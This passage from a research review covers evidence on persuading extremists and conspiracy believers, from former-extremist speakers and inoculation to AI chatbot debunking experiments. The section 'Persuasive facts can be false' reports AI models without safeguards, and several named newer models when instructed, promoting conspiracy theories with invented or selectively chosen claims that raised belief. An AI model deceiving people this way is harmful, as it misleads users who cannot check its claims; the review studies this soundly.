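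The conclusion also depends on comparing these readers' scores with the average for everyone. A campaigner choosing a speaker needs to know whether naming a former extremist makes the message more or less credible to the same readers than naming nobody. The study's model allows that comparison. For readers one standard deviation (0.91) above average in ethnocentrism, it gives:

No source: −0.10 − 0.32 × 0.91 = −0.39

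Former extremist: −0.08 − 0.15 × 0.91 = −0.22

Police officer: 0.12 − 0.12 × 0.91 = 0.01

So these readers found the warning, if anything, more credible when it came from a former extremist than when no source was named, although the difference of 0.17 is just within its margin of error. Among readers one standard deviation below average, the same label lowered credibility by about 0.13. Supporters of using former extremists would roughly predict this pattern, since they recommend them for insiders and not for the general public, but they wouldn't predict that the police officer did even better.

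That doesn't make police officers the right speakers everywhere. Koehler and colleagues note that some far-right militias are openly hostile to the police, and that trust in the British police is lowest among Muslims in areas the authorities consider at risk. Their experiment measured whether people believed a warning against joining, not whether anyone changed their mind or whether a member would listen to a plea to leave.

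Two earlier experiments put former extremists in front of real audiences. A German trial with 564 students studied workshops that a former right-wing extremist held for school classes. A Danish trial with 1,931 young people used monologues by five former extremists, scripted by a theatre company. Both found signs that audiences thought the speakers were authentic. But the control groups got no workshop or performance, so neither trial could separate the effect of the speaker's past from that of the rest of the event, and an actor with the same script might have done just as well.

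### Defector videos

ICSVE has produced more than 180 short clips of ISIS insiders denouncing the group. Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) describe 16 Facebook campaigns that used the clips, but say only that their measures "possibly suggest" positive changes in attitudes and behaviour online. Speckhard, Ghazi and Ellenberg analysed 1,185 comments on 89 of the centre's Arabic-language YouTube videos, only about 13 per video. As with the State Department's 2013 video, the comments can't show whether anyone's views changed.

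All 89 videos had ambiguous or pro-ISIS titles, so people searching for ISIS material could come across them. This may get the videos to the right audience, but like RICU's methods, it risks making people feel tricked. A viewer who expected propaganda may blame the defector who appears instead.

Defectors may also be credible to sympathizers partly because they haven't changed much. According to a press report in a U.S. State Department memo about the department's defector campaign, defectors were outraged by ISIS's brutality against Sunnis but didn't talk about its executions of Christians or Yazidis. A sponsor who insists on a complete change of heart may end up with a speaker whom sympathizers consider a traitor, while a less demanding sponsor gives a platform to someone who may still hold some of the group's views or go back to it. Koehler and colleagues see the same dilemma in using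 former extremists as mentors.

### Mentors and exit programmes

A mentor has months to earn trust, while viewers' trust in a video depends on how its speaker is labelled. Braddock and Morrison distinguish functional trust, such as a client's trust in a lawyer, from personal trust, such as trust in a friend. Someone leaving an extremist group may trust a mentor to find him a flat and still ignore the mentor's political opinions.

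Functional trust may be enough to get some people out of an extremist group, because it is why they joined. After the Bloody Sunday killings of 1972, many people who were not committed to a united Ireland joined the Provisional IRA because they trusted it to defend their neighbourhoods. A mentor who could offer such a recruit safety might have achieved more than one who argued about Irish history.

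An intelligence-led programme in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia helps right-wing extremists leave extremism, and a rare evaluation found that its clients trusted it and considered it credible. This is good evidence that a link to the security services doesn't rule out trust in this kind of relationship. But the evaluation can't show that such links do no harm, because its evidence came from people who had been willing to deal with an intelligence programme and would have missed anyone the link had deterred.

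Links to the authorities matter most when a client has something to hide. If a mentor must report crimes, a client who wants to talk about an old assault has to consider whether he could go to prison for it. But a mentor who promises secrecy may learn of a planned attack and be unable to warn anyone without breaking his word. A mentor who explains at the start what he must report still faces this conflict, but he spares the client the sort of discovery that angered SuperSisters' readers.

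Voluntary entry probably helps build trust too, but it makes success very hard to attribute to the programme. Suppose a movement has 100 members, 30 of whom already have doubts. Without help, 60% of the doubters and 10% of the others would leave within two years. A programme takes on 20 of the doubters and has no effect on them. Twelve leave anyway, so it reports a 60% success rate. Of the 80 members outside the programme, 13 leave (6 of the other 10 doubters and 7 of the 70 without doubts), which is about 16%, so the useless programme looks nearly four times as good as no programme.

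Compulsory entry would reduce this bias but introduce another, because clients whose release from prison depends on progress have a strong incentive to fake it. A programme with more applicants than places could choose at random who starts now and who waits, but few officials would want to defend keeping a potentially violent man on a waiting list. It would be easier to assign clients at random to different kinds of mentor, such as former extremists and social workers. Everyone would get help, and after a few years evaluators would know which kind of mentor did better, but not whether either kind was better than having no mentor.

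## Persuading without taking away the listener's choice

A mentor can earn a client's trust and still provoke reactance by giving orders. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to persuade people while leaving them free to disagree, from softer wording to long private conversations. Nearly all the good evidence comes from studies of people who weren't extremists.

### Softer wording

Psychologists call the gentler style "autonomy-supportive". The sender gives reasons, admits that the advice is hard to follow, offers options and says "could" instead of "must". In the controlling style, the sender gives orders and relies on shame. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) compared the two styles among 25,718 people in 89 countries and, unusually, included a group that got no message.

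Feelings of defiance averaged 2.54 after the supportive message, 2.79 after the controlling one and 2.79 with no message. So the supportive message reduced defiance by about 0.16 standard deviations, and the controlling one didn't increase it. Neither message meaningfully changed how much people intended to keep their distance from others. Most participants already followed the rules and felt little defiance, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who are strongly opposed to a message.

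A simpler technique is to add "but you are free to accept or refuse" to a request. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people, on requests such as giving someone change for the bus. On average, the phrase increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations. But only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The phrase may still help a little, but asking for bus fare is a much smaller request than asking someone to leave a movement, which can mean losing all their friends.

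Some senders end a message by reminding readers that they are free to choose, with a line such as "the decision is yours". Bessarabova, in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*, found signs that this suits forceful messages better than gentle ones, and that it may make gentle ones less persuasive. This may be because the reminder draws attention to pressure that readers hadn't noticed.

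Reducing reactance doesn't guarantee persuasion. In *Examining the Use of Alternative Restoration Scripts on the Psychological Reactance Process*, Bernard tested messages about exercise and nutrition on 396 people. Forceful language provoked more anger and negative thoughts than gentle language, but also produced more positive attitudes.

### Rewriting a commanding message

Suppose a charity wants to discourage donations to an extreme but legal group. The table shows a commanding and a gentler version of an invented message.

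| Commanding version | Gentler version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "You must stop giving this group money." | "You might want to check where your money goes before you give again." | A suggestion replaces an order |
| "It is impossible to deny that its leaders spent donations on cars." | "Court records show that its leaders spent donations on cars." | Evidence replaces an absolute claim |
| "Only a fool would still trust them." | "Many people gave because they wanted to help civilians." | Respect for the donor's motive replaces an insult |
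| "Give to a medical charity instead." | "You could give to a medical charity, or ask the group for its accounts." | Two options replace one instruction |
| (no closing line) | "The decision is yours." | A reminder of the reader's freedom |

Removing the insult may matter most, because only the insult reversed people's attitudes in the experiment by Allen and colleagues. The closing line may be unnecessary, since the rest of the message is gentle. That line would also be misleading if the group were banned, because funding a banned group is a crime in many countries.

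If the gentler version worked better, the charity couldn't tell whether the tone or the court records made the difference. To test tone alone, it would have to mention the records in both versions. Research on how much reactance reduces persuasion suggests that the gain from a gentler tone would probably be small.

### Getting people to make the argument themselves

People may accept an argument more easily if they thought of it themselves. In *Countering Terrorist Narratives*, Carthy and Sarma (2021) tested this idea, known as self-persuasion, with 150 participants. According to *How feasible is a counter-narrative in preventing radicalisation?* on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, the participants were undergraduates, and the researchers wrote a pro-Hamas text designed to make terrorist violence seem legitimate. Some students also got a generic counter-narrative with rational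 arguments against Hamas's use of violence, while others had to come up with their own counter-arguments.

Beforehand, the students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Students who made their own counter-narrative saw terrorist violence as less legitimate, whatever their score. The generic counter-narrative had little effect on low scorers and seemed to backfire among the highest scorers. According to the Leiden blog, the highest scorers ended up seeing Hamas's violence as more legitimate "than if they’d been exposed to nothing at all".

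Whether that was backfire depends on the comparison group. The experiment included a control group and a group that read only the pro-Hamas text. If the highest scorers did worse than similar students who had read only the pro-Hamas text, the counter-narrative backfired. If they did worse only than students who never saw that text, the counter-narrative may just have failed to undo the text's influence. *Preventing violent radicalisation* (Carthy, 2020), the thesis that includes this experiment, reports that the pro-Hamas text had less effect on better critical thinkers. That makes backfire more plausible, because it would have left little influence to undo.

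The subgroup was small, though. Four equal groups would have had about 38 students each, so the top quarter of scorers who read the generic message would be only nine or ten people. The generic message in this study did worst among people who think carefully, whereas the messages in the ISIS experiment did worst among people who wanted firm, quick answers. Both findings could be true, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues pointed out that backfire that keeps appearing in different subgroups may be due to chance.

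Self-persuasion has better support here than the generic message, but it isn't clear that freedom is why it worked. Students who had to invent arguments probably thought harder than those who only read some. Having just argued against violence, they may also have wanted to give consistent answers. They were also following an instruction, which seems unlikely to restore someone's autonomy.

A Hamas supporter given the same task could refuse it, or write weak arguments and enjoy refuting them. Carthy and Sarma partly anticipate this. According to a summary of their recommendations, when someone's extremist views are deeply embedded, the main task may be to overcome their resistance to the whole idea of a counter-narrative.

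### Stories

Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, explain why stories may persuade people better than arguments do. In their example, someone who hears that immigrants are only a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs. A story about one immigrant's life gives the listener less to contradict and may not seem like an attempt to persuade. Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation" and think it makes people less likely to argue back. Hassan and colleagues add that people may identify with a character and come to sympathize with the character's views.

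This theory fits someone who is willing to be absorbed in a story. A neo-Nazi who sees a former member of the movement in a video can guess how the story ends and recognize the attempt to persuade him. He may be unable to deny that the speaker was abandoned by his friends in prison, but he can decide that the speaker was weak. *Mass Media and Persuasion* (2022), a review by the radicalization research centre ICSR, concludes that mass media alone rarely, if ever, change people's foundational beliefs.

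Tests of counter-narratives often can't isolate the effect of the story. For example, Carthy and colleagues describe an experiment by Frischlich and colleagues that used videos combining storytelling with emotional appeals, perspective-taking and counter-arguments. If such a video works, any of these could be the reason.

Storytelling can also conflict with respect for the listener's choice. *Development of a Codebook of Online Anti-Vaccination Rhetoric* cites research suggesting that weak arguments are more persuasive when people are absorbed in a story. If a story works because listeners have stopped checking its claims, they may feel free to choose but be less able to judge what they hear. Recruiters can use stories to the same effect.

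### Inoculation

Inoculation is meant to turn reactance against the extremists. The sender warns people that someone will try to persuade them and shows them how to answer, so that they resist the propaganda when it comes. *The Efficacy of Communicative Inoculation as Counter-Radicalization* (Braddock, 2018) tested this with 357 people from an online panel. All of them read left-wing or right-wing extremist propaganda, and most first read an inoculation message attributed to either a researcher or a former extremist.

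| Response to the propaganda | Inoculated | Not inoculated |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-arguing | 4.09 | 3.34 |
| Anger | 3.69 | 3.42 |
| Credibility of the extremist group | 46.77 | 56.51 |
| Intention to support the group | 35.41 | 44.96 |

The difference in anger was not statistically significant (p = .08), but the others were. Intention to support the group was about 0.3 standard deviations lower among inoculated people. These figures are approximate, because Braddock's slides also give averages of 32.56 for people who read the researcher's message and 33.83 for those who read the former extremist's, which cannot combine to give an average of 35.41. The difference between the two speakers was not significant.

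The published version, *Vaccinating Against Hate* (Braddock, 2019), argues that inoculated people supported the extremist group less because they felt more reactance to its propaganda and found the group less credible. But Braddock randomly assigned only the inoculation message, so people who already disliked the group may have been both angrier at its propaganda and less willing to support it.

Part of the effect may also have come from the warning itself, not the counter-arguments. *Interventions Targeting Misinformation, Disinformation and Malinformation for Reducing and Countering Violent Extremism*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that the warning attributed one of the messages to a "political extremist group". That label alone could lower a group's credibility. Braddock found that ideology made no difference, but only white participants could be assigned to the right-wing propaganda,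 so the groups being compared weren't alike.

Other researchers have avoided naming any movement. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* tested a training video that didn't mention Islam or radicalization, yet made people harder to mislead with either kind of disinformation. Unlike many of the prevention programmes that did harm, the video didn't single out Muslims. In *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques*, Saleh, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) found that *Radicalise*, an online game that prepares players for recruiters' methods, increased their resistance.

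These studies mostly concern people whom extremists haven't yet convinced. Braddock's research mostly aims to stop people from becoming violent, which Braddock told On the Media's *Neutralizing Hateful Propaganda* is much easier than bringing them back. The warning comes too late for committed members, who may think the person giving it is the manipulator. Their movement may already have inoculated them by telling them that outsiders would lie about it.

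### Private conversations with extremists

Counter Conversations, the successor to One2One, reached people much closer to the intended audience. ISD, a counter-extremism think tank, searched Facebook for people who supported extreme-right or Islamist violence (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, *Counter Conversations*, 2018). Software narrowed more than 42,000 accounts to about 7,000 that seemed to use violent or dehumanizing language. Researchers reviewed 1,600 of these by hand and chose 814 people. Counsellors, former extremists and survivors of attacks then sent private messages to 569 of them.

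Of those 569 people, 112 replied and 76 exchanged at least five messages. Eight, or about 1.4% of the people contacted, showed signs of a possible positive effect, such as saying that the conversation had changed their views or asking to continue it by phone or in person. Two in five of those who suggested they had changed their minds, at most three people, stopped posting extremist content on their own pages, though they may have continued in private.

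The most successful conversations were much like those reactance theory would recommend. One outreach worker began by showing interest ("Could you tell me more about what you are sharing") and then offered a different view without judging. More forceful workers also got replies, but their conversations showed signs of a positive effect less often. Vague friendliness, such as a remark about someone's love of Jane Austen, rarely achieved anything, and all eight promising conversations dealt openly with extremism.

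But the workers chose their own styles, so the effects of skill, speed and tone are hard to separate. The worker who replied fastest kept more than 80% of conversations going past five messages and had one with over 500 exchanges. A forceful worker who replied just as quickly might have done as well.

The people in these conversations also had less choice than they appeared to have. Workers had to explain the project if someone asked, which happened seven times, and each time the person either ended the conversation or became aggressive. People who ask are probably already suspicious, so the explanation may not have caused all the hostility. But some of the others might also have left if they had known why a stranger was writing to them.

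Davey and colleagues acknowledge that the outreach could have hardened some people's views and that they couldn't tell whether it had. ISD lacked the staff to contact 245 of the people it had chosen. If it had picked those 245 at random, it could have compared their later posts with those of the people it did contact. This could have detected a large rise or fall in extremist posting, though not changes in private beliefs.

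Motivational interviewing is a more structured way to talk to people who don't want to change. Counsellors, who first used it with problem drinkers, ask open questions and help clients voice their own reasons for changing. There is very little evidence on its use with extremists. The closest example may be the Motivational and Engagement Intervention, which the prison and probation service in England and Wales piloted with convicted extremists in 2010 and 2011. *Intervening with Extremist Offenders* (Dean, Lloyd and colleagues, 2018) examined how staff carried out the pilot, but its qualitative methods can't show whether the intervention made anyone less likely to reoffend.

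### Is it the listening?

The best evidence on conversation comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners visit voters, ask about their views without judging them and exchange personal stories. In Kalla and Broockman's main experiment, canvassers reached 2,374 American voters. Some voters had a full conversation about unauthorized immigrants, including stories about times when someone had shown them compassion. Others heard only the arguments, and a control group talked briefly about something else.

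The full conversation improved attitudes to immigrants by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over the following months, while the arguments alone had no detectable effect. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is 1.6 points. On average, voters strongly supported 33% of the pro-immigrant policies, up from 29%. Support for these policies was still higher three to six months later, but by then the reduction in prejudice could have been due to chance (p < .08). The effect is small but notable, because lasting effects are rare in this field.

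Full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the shorter ones 5, so the extra attention might explain the result. Kalla and Broockman reply that longer conversations didn't work better in their second experiment, about transgender people. In that experiment, showing voters a video of other people's stories worked equally well whether or not voters and canvassers also exchanged their own. This suggests that voters don't need to tell their own stories to be persuaded.

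*Listen for a change?* tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Trained canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly decided whether each canvasser would tell a persuasive story and, separately, whether the canvasser would listen attentively and without judgement. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more, but it didn't make them easier to persuade or change their views on its own.

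This is strong evidence that, at least on immigration, the story matters more than the listening. Attention alone is also an unlikely explanation, since people who heard no story still had a conversation. Autonomy is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a story lets listeners draw their own conclusions, and the researchers didn't compare it with a story that ended by telling listeners what to do.

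Listening may still matter more with extremists. People in the experiment had agreed to talk, but an extremist who gets an unexpected Facebook message can block the sender at once. If he feels someone is listening, he may stay long enough to hear the story.

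## AI conversations that argue against conspiracy and hateful beliefs

When Kalla and Broockman's canvassers gave voters only arguments, the voters' attitudes didn't detectably change. Chatbots that do little except argue have produced much larger changes, though mostly in people's beliefs about events rather than their feelings about other groups.

### How the conversations work

In September 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, introduced the method that most later studies have copied. It has five steps:

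1. Participants describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence that convinces them.
2. An AI model condenses this into one statement, and participants rate their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis leaves out anyone who scores below 50.
3. The researchers randomly assign the believers to talk to a chatbot about their theory or about something unrelated.
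4. The chatbot that discusses the theory sees each person's rating and reasons, and has instructions to talk the person out of it. It answers those reasons over three rounds, which take about eight minutes, and the person can reply each time.
5. Everyone rates the same statement again.

The two experiments included 2,190 believers. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Overall, the conversations reduced belief by about 20%. When participants in the first experiment rated their theories again after ten days and after two months, their belief had not significantly recovered. But few people gave up their theory entirely. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who talked with the AI ended below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group, so nearly three-quarters still didn't lean against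 their theory.

These effects are 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, whereas Stasielowicz found an average of 0.16 for interventions against conspiracy beliefs. The design explains part of the gap. Everyone started at 50 or above, which narrowed the spread of scores to a standard deviation of only about 15 points. With a standard deviation of 20, the effects would be 0.84 and 0.62, still several times Stasielowicz's average.

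In June 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says the researchers had found that they applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had left stray rows in the public data. In September Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. That is reassuring because the same few researchers ran most of the other studies of this method.

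### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied beliefs that are closer to extremist propaganda than the belief that the moon landings were faked. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six theories, for example that the evidence for the Holocaust is exaggerated or that a secretive, Jewish-influenced group controls the world's governments and media.

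The researchers randomly assigned these people to three groups. One discussed the theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A control group talked to the model about working from home. The third group also talked to it about working from home, then read a notice saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous.

The researchers instructed the model to make the strongest case it could and not to assume that people would "become alienated by a strong and definitive argument", but also to focus on facts rather than scolding. After these conversations, belief was 13.1 points lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7) and 9.3 points lower than in the group that only read the notice.

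The two figures put the notice group about 4 points below the control group, so on average, people who learned that an AI considered their belief dangerous did not believe it more strongly. This is a useful test of backfire because the notice passed judgement on people's beliefs without giving them any reason to change their minds, and the control group got no such message. The notice was a mild provocation, though, and the average could hide a bad reaction among a few people. The study's descriptions of the notice also differ on whether it called the belief antisemitic, which people might have found more insulting.

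The notice also made the researchers' opinion obvious. If participants had lowered their ratings just to please the researchers, the notice should have worked about as well as the conversation.

Prewritten rebuttals would have missed many of the participants' reasons, but a chatbot can answer an argument that nobody else in the study has raised. Of the claims made in support of the Great Replacement theory, which alleges that Jews are deliberately changing the make-up of the population, 60% came from only one person each.

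About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered the questions again. Rabb and colleagues estimate that 49% of the original effect remained. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 to 67.4 after the conversation and was 70.3 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the fall remained. The two percentages differ because belief also fell in the control group, probably through regression to the mean. If half of the 13.1-point effect remained, belief in the control group must have fallen by 5 or 6 points. The 49% comes from a method that relates each person's later change to their immediate change, not from a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups, but the direct comparison also found a significant effect on belief.

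The conversations had less effect on people's feelings about Jews. Favourability, again on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by only about 1 point compared with the control group, which could easily be chance. Among the 266 people who had started below 50, it rose by 7.3 points. These figures imply an average effect of about −0.8 points on everyone else, too small to distinguish from zero. The overall average therefore hid a benefit among the people with the most hostile attitudes, the opposite of the backfire that senders fear. The gain may not have lasted, because favourability among these people did not differ significantly in the direct comparison at the follow-up.

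### Do facts do the work?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which ones made it effective. In their first experiment, they divided 1,290 believers into eight groups. They used two of the groups to test different ways of measuring belief, which made no detectable difference. The table shows the results for the other six.

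| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI aims to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did detectably worse than the standard one. A 2025 version of *Just the facts* had reported no effect from conversations without facts. The newer figure is a drop in belief of 3.8 points, which is clearly above zero, but belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that discussed something unrelated. The version without facts left out both reasoning and evidence, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

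Without facts, the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy. This had little effect, although stories had worked for the canvassers. The kind of belief may explain the difference. Evidence can settle who carried out the 9/11 attacks, but a dislike of immigrants may not depend on any claim that someone could refute. Another possible reason is that a chatbot has no life of its own to tell stories about.

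Reactance theory predicts that people will resist when persuasion is obvious, so the groups that expected persuasion or a debate should have changed their minds less. The experiment found no detectable drop in either group, but it could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect. Being open about the AI's aim may therefore have reduced the effect by a few points. The researchers didn't measure anger or a sense of threat, so some people may have been annoyed and persuaded at the same time.

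A second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's reasons. The single message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58% to 101%. Only 0.8% of people quit after starting the single-message version, compared with 5.1% for the full conversation. If a longer exchange risks provoking a quarrel, a single message that answers the person's reasons might work nearly as well.

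Another possible explanation, that people believe the chatbot because they think machines are neutral, has some evidence against it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had all 955 participants talk to GPT-4o, but told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief fell by about 10 points among people who discussed a conspiracy theory and by 5 among people who discussed another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific one. Being told it was an expert rather than an AI made no significant difference.

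When people in the expert group commented afterwards on their conversation with the disguised AI, 45% wrote as if they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. But Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), who work separately from Costello's group, conclude in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI". If they are right, being recognized as a machine makes a chatbot less persuasive, at least on health. Either way, a special trust in machines doesn't seem to explain the effect.

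### Persuasive facts can be false

Claims don't have to be true to change people's minds. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were each unsure about some conspiracy theory. Across four experiments, they had AI models argue for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version was about as persuasive in both directions.

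Automated fact-checks rated 26.5% of the unguarded model's claims as false when it promoted a conspiracy theory, and 11.8% when it opposed one. Participants had no easy way to check these claims during the conversation. They rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more when the model argued for a conspiracy than when it argued against one.

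Telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate information reduced the rise in conspiracy belief to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0. The remaining rise shows that a model can mislead people by presenting true facts selectively. Companies' safeguards varied. When researchers told newer models to promote conspiracies and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

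An AI persuader could therefore make someone's beliefs worse without provoking any reactance, because the person might believe its mistakes. A test that measured only anger would miss this. The damage may be repairable, although the evidence comes from people who had believed the false claims for only a few minutes. When a second conversation corrected the unguarded model's false claims, their belief ended about 6 points below where it had started.

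### When little is known

If debunking works mainly through facts, it should be harder just after a shocking event, before the facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about the attacks.

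Compared with an unrelated chat, the debunking conversations lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump attack and 7.5 after Kirk's death, about half the effect in the 2024 study. They also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of 15 verified facts, which couldn't answer people's particular suspicions.

Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump. In conversations about the shooting, the model relied less on evidence than it had when debunking older theories. It more often urged caution while facts were missing, asked questions or recommended reliable sources. So people can become less certain of a theory even when nobody can disprove it. The researchers didn't randomly vary these tactics, so they can't tell which helped.

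Evidence is mixed on whether this caution carries over to later events. Two months after the first attack on Trump, another gunman hid on Trump's property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of thinking the truth about the second incident would stay hidden. After Kirk's death, a similar follow-up about a shooting at a Michigan church found no significant effect.

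AI models can also get recent events wrong. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. Someone who already suspects a cover-up could take that error as strong evidence of one. Only seven of these people were among the believers in the main analysis, too few to affect the average much.

### The strongest believers

These experiments can compare strong and weak believers, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study of corrections could not. In the 2024 study, the conversations worked less well for people who considered their theory important to their worldview. Those who rated its importance as high as possible still lowered their belief by 5.8 points more than the control group (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4).

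Rabb and colleagues likewise found a weaker effect among people who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall, and among those with the least favourable views of Jews. But Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election and found that belief fell most among the strongest deniers. Some of that fall could be regression to the mean. The experiments after the Trump and Kirk attacks accounted for this by comparing participants with equally strong believers who had an unrelated chat. Stronger initial belief made no significant difference to the effect in the Trump experiment and was associated with a somewhat larger effect in the Kirk experiment.

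A movement's members also tend to have friends who agree with them. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, participants reported how many people close to them shared their theory. Among the quarter with the most support, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group.

Results for strong believers therefore range from a smaller benefit to a larger one, and none of these groups got worse on average. This is better evidence against worldview backfire than the experiments with short corrections, though the most committed subgroups were small.

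### Should the chatbot disagree, or make the user do it?

Carthy and Sarma had students write their own arguments against terrorist violence. A chatbot could try something similar by defending the user's opinion and asking the user to argue against it. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, compared this with an ordinary disagreement. Of their 527 American participants, 469 talked to GPT-5.1 about issues such as voting by mail. Some defended their own opinion against the chatbot, while others had to argue against their own opinion as the chatbot defended it. The remaining 58 wrote essays without a chatbot.

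Zhu and colleagues expected the people who argued against their own opinion to change more, because that exercise has worked in classroom debates. Instead, the people who faced a disagreeing chatbot moved further towards the other side on the issue, by 0.20 standard deviations, and their feelings about the two sides became less lopsided, by 0.21. The researchers suggest that hearing a fluent defence of their real opinion discouraged the first group from reconsidering it. A chatbot that played an extremist recruiter so that a sympathizer could practise refuting him might have the same problem, since it would give the sympathizer well-made arguments for the movement.

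Arguing against oneself may have delayed benefits. Participants who did this scored higher on a measure of empathy when they returned two weeks later, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and call for a larger test.

Tone mattered less than the researchers expected. Among people defending their own views, an adversarial debate did no detectable harm compared with a collaborative discussion, although the researchers had predicted it would make them hold those views more firmly. The collaborative tone did help people who were arguing against their own views.

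Worryingly, support for democratic norms fell among people who defended their views against the chatbot, compared with those who did so in an essay (0.35 standard deviations, p = .024). This may be a false alarm, because few people wrote essays and 44% of all answers given beforehand were already at the top of the scale, which left more room for a fall than a rise. Even so, the result is a reason to measure more than one outcome. The improvement in feelings about opponents had also disappeared by the second session, when participants discussed a different issue.

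### Who took part, and who would talk to such a chatbot

Everyone in these experiments had volunteered online, usually for pay, which gives people a reason to stay in a conversation they might otherwise leave. Only about a fifth of the people ISD contacted on Facebook replied. If a chatbot got the same response rate and lowered belief by 13.1 points among those who replied, the average fall across everyone it contacted would be about 2.6 points. Even that estimate assumes that extremists would respond like volunteers, and the people most likely to react badly may be among those who never reply.

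In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking conversation but before the final questions, compared with 3 in the unrelated-chat group, though the debunking group was only twice as large. The researchers counted these people as unchanged, but some may have left angry and more convinced than before, and those are the people researchers most need to follow when studying backfire. A more pessimistic analysis still found that the conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories compared with the unrelated chat, so the dropouts don't account for the average benefit.

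Few participants are likely to have been committed extremists. About half of the people Rabb and colleagues surveyed believed at least one antisemitic theory, so believing one is a loose test of extremism. Nearly four in five of the believers in the experiment rated Jews at 50 or above for favourability. The sample must have included some people with serious prejudices, but the researchers didn't ask whether anyone belonged to an extremist group.

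Changes in belief also don't show that anyone became less likely to commit violence. Participants in the Kirk experiment rated how justified they thought violence and threats against political opponents were. Support averaged 12.1 out of 100 after the debunking conversation and 12.0 after the unrelated chat. Support was low to start with, so it had little room to fall. The result gives no sign that arguing with people about a political killing made them more or less violent.

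The danger most specific to this kind of persuasion is that believers will see the chatbot as part of the plot. Someone who thinks that Jews control the technology companies may expect a technology company's product to deny it. Rabb and colleagues warn that a debunking chatbot could reinforce a theory in this way, and suggest being open about its goals and instructions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people primed to see a chatbot as biased were less likely to find it persuasive and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. These results show a loss of influence rather than backfire. In the pooled data from *Just the Facts*, people with fairly low trust in AI still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group, but they had all been willing to talk to an AI.

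Hiding the chatbot's identity would be a poor solution. Boissin and colleagues found no significant benefit from presenting it as an expert, and a believer who learned it was a chatbot would have real evidence that someone had tried to deceive him.

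## Unrequested AI replies, disclosure and consent

The believers in the debunking experiments had all agreed to talk to an AI. People who post hateful or extremist material online usually haven't, and an argument they didn't ask for may feel more like pressure.
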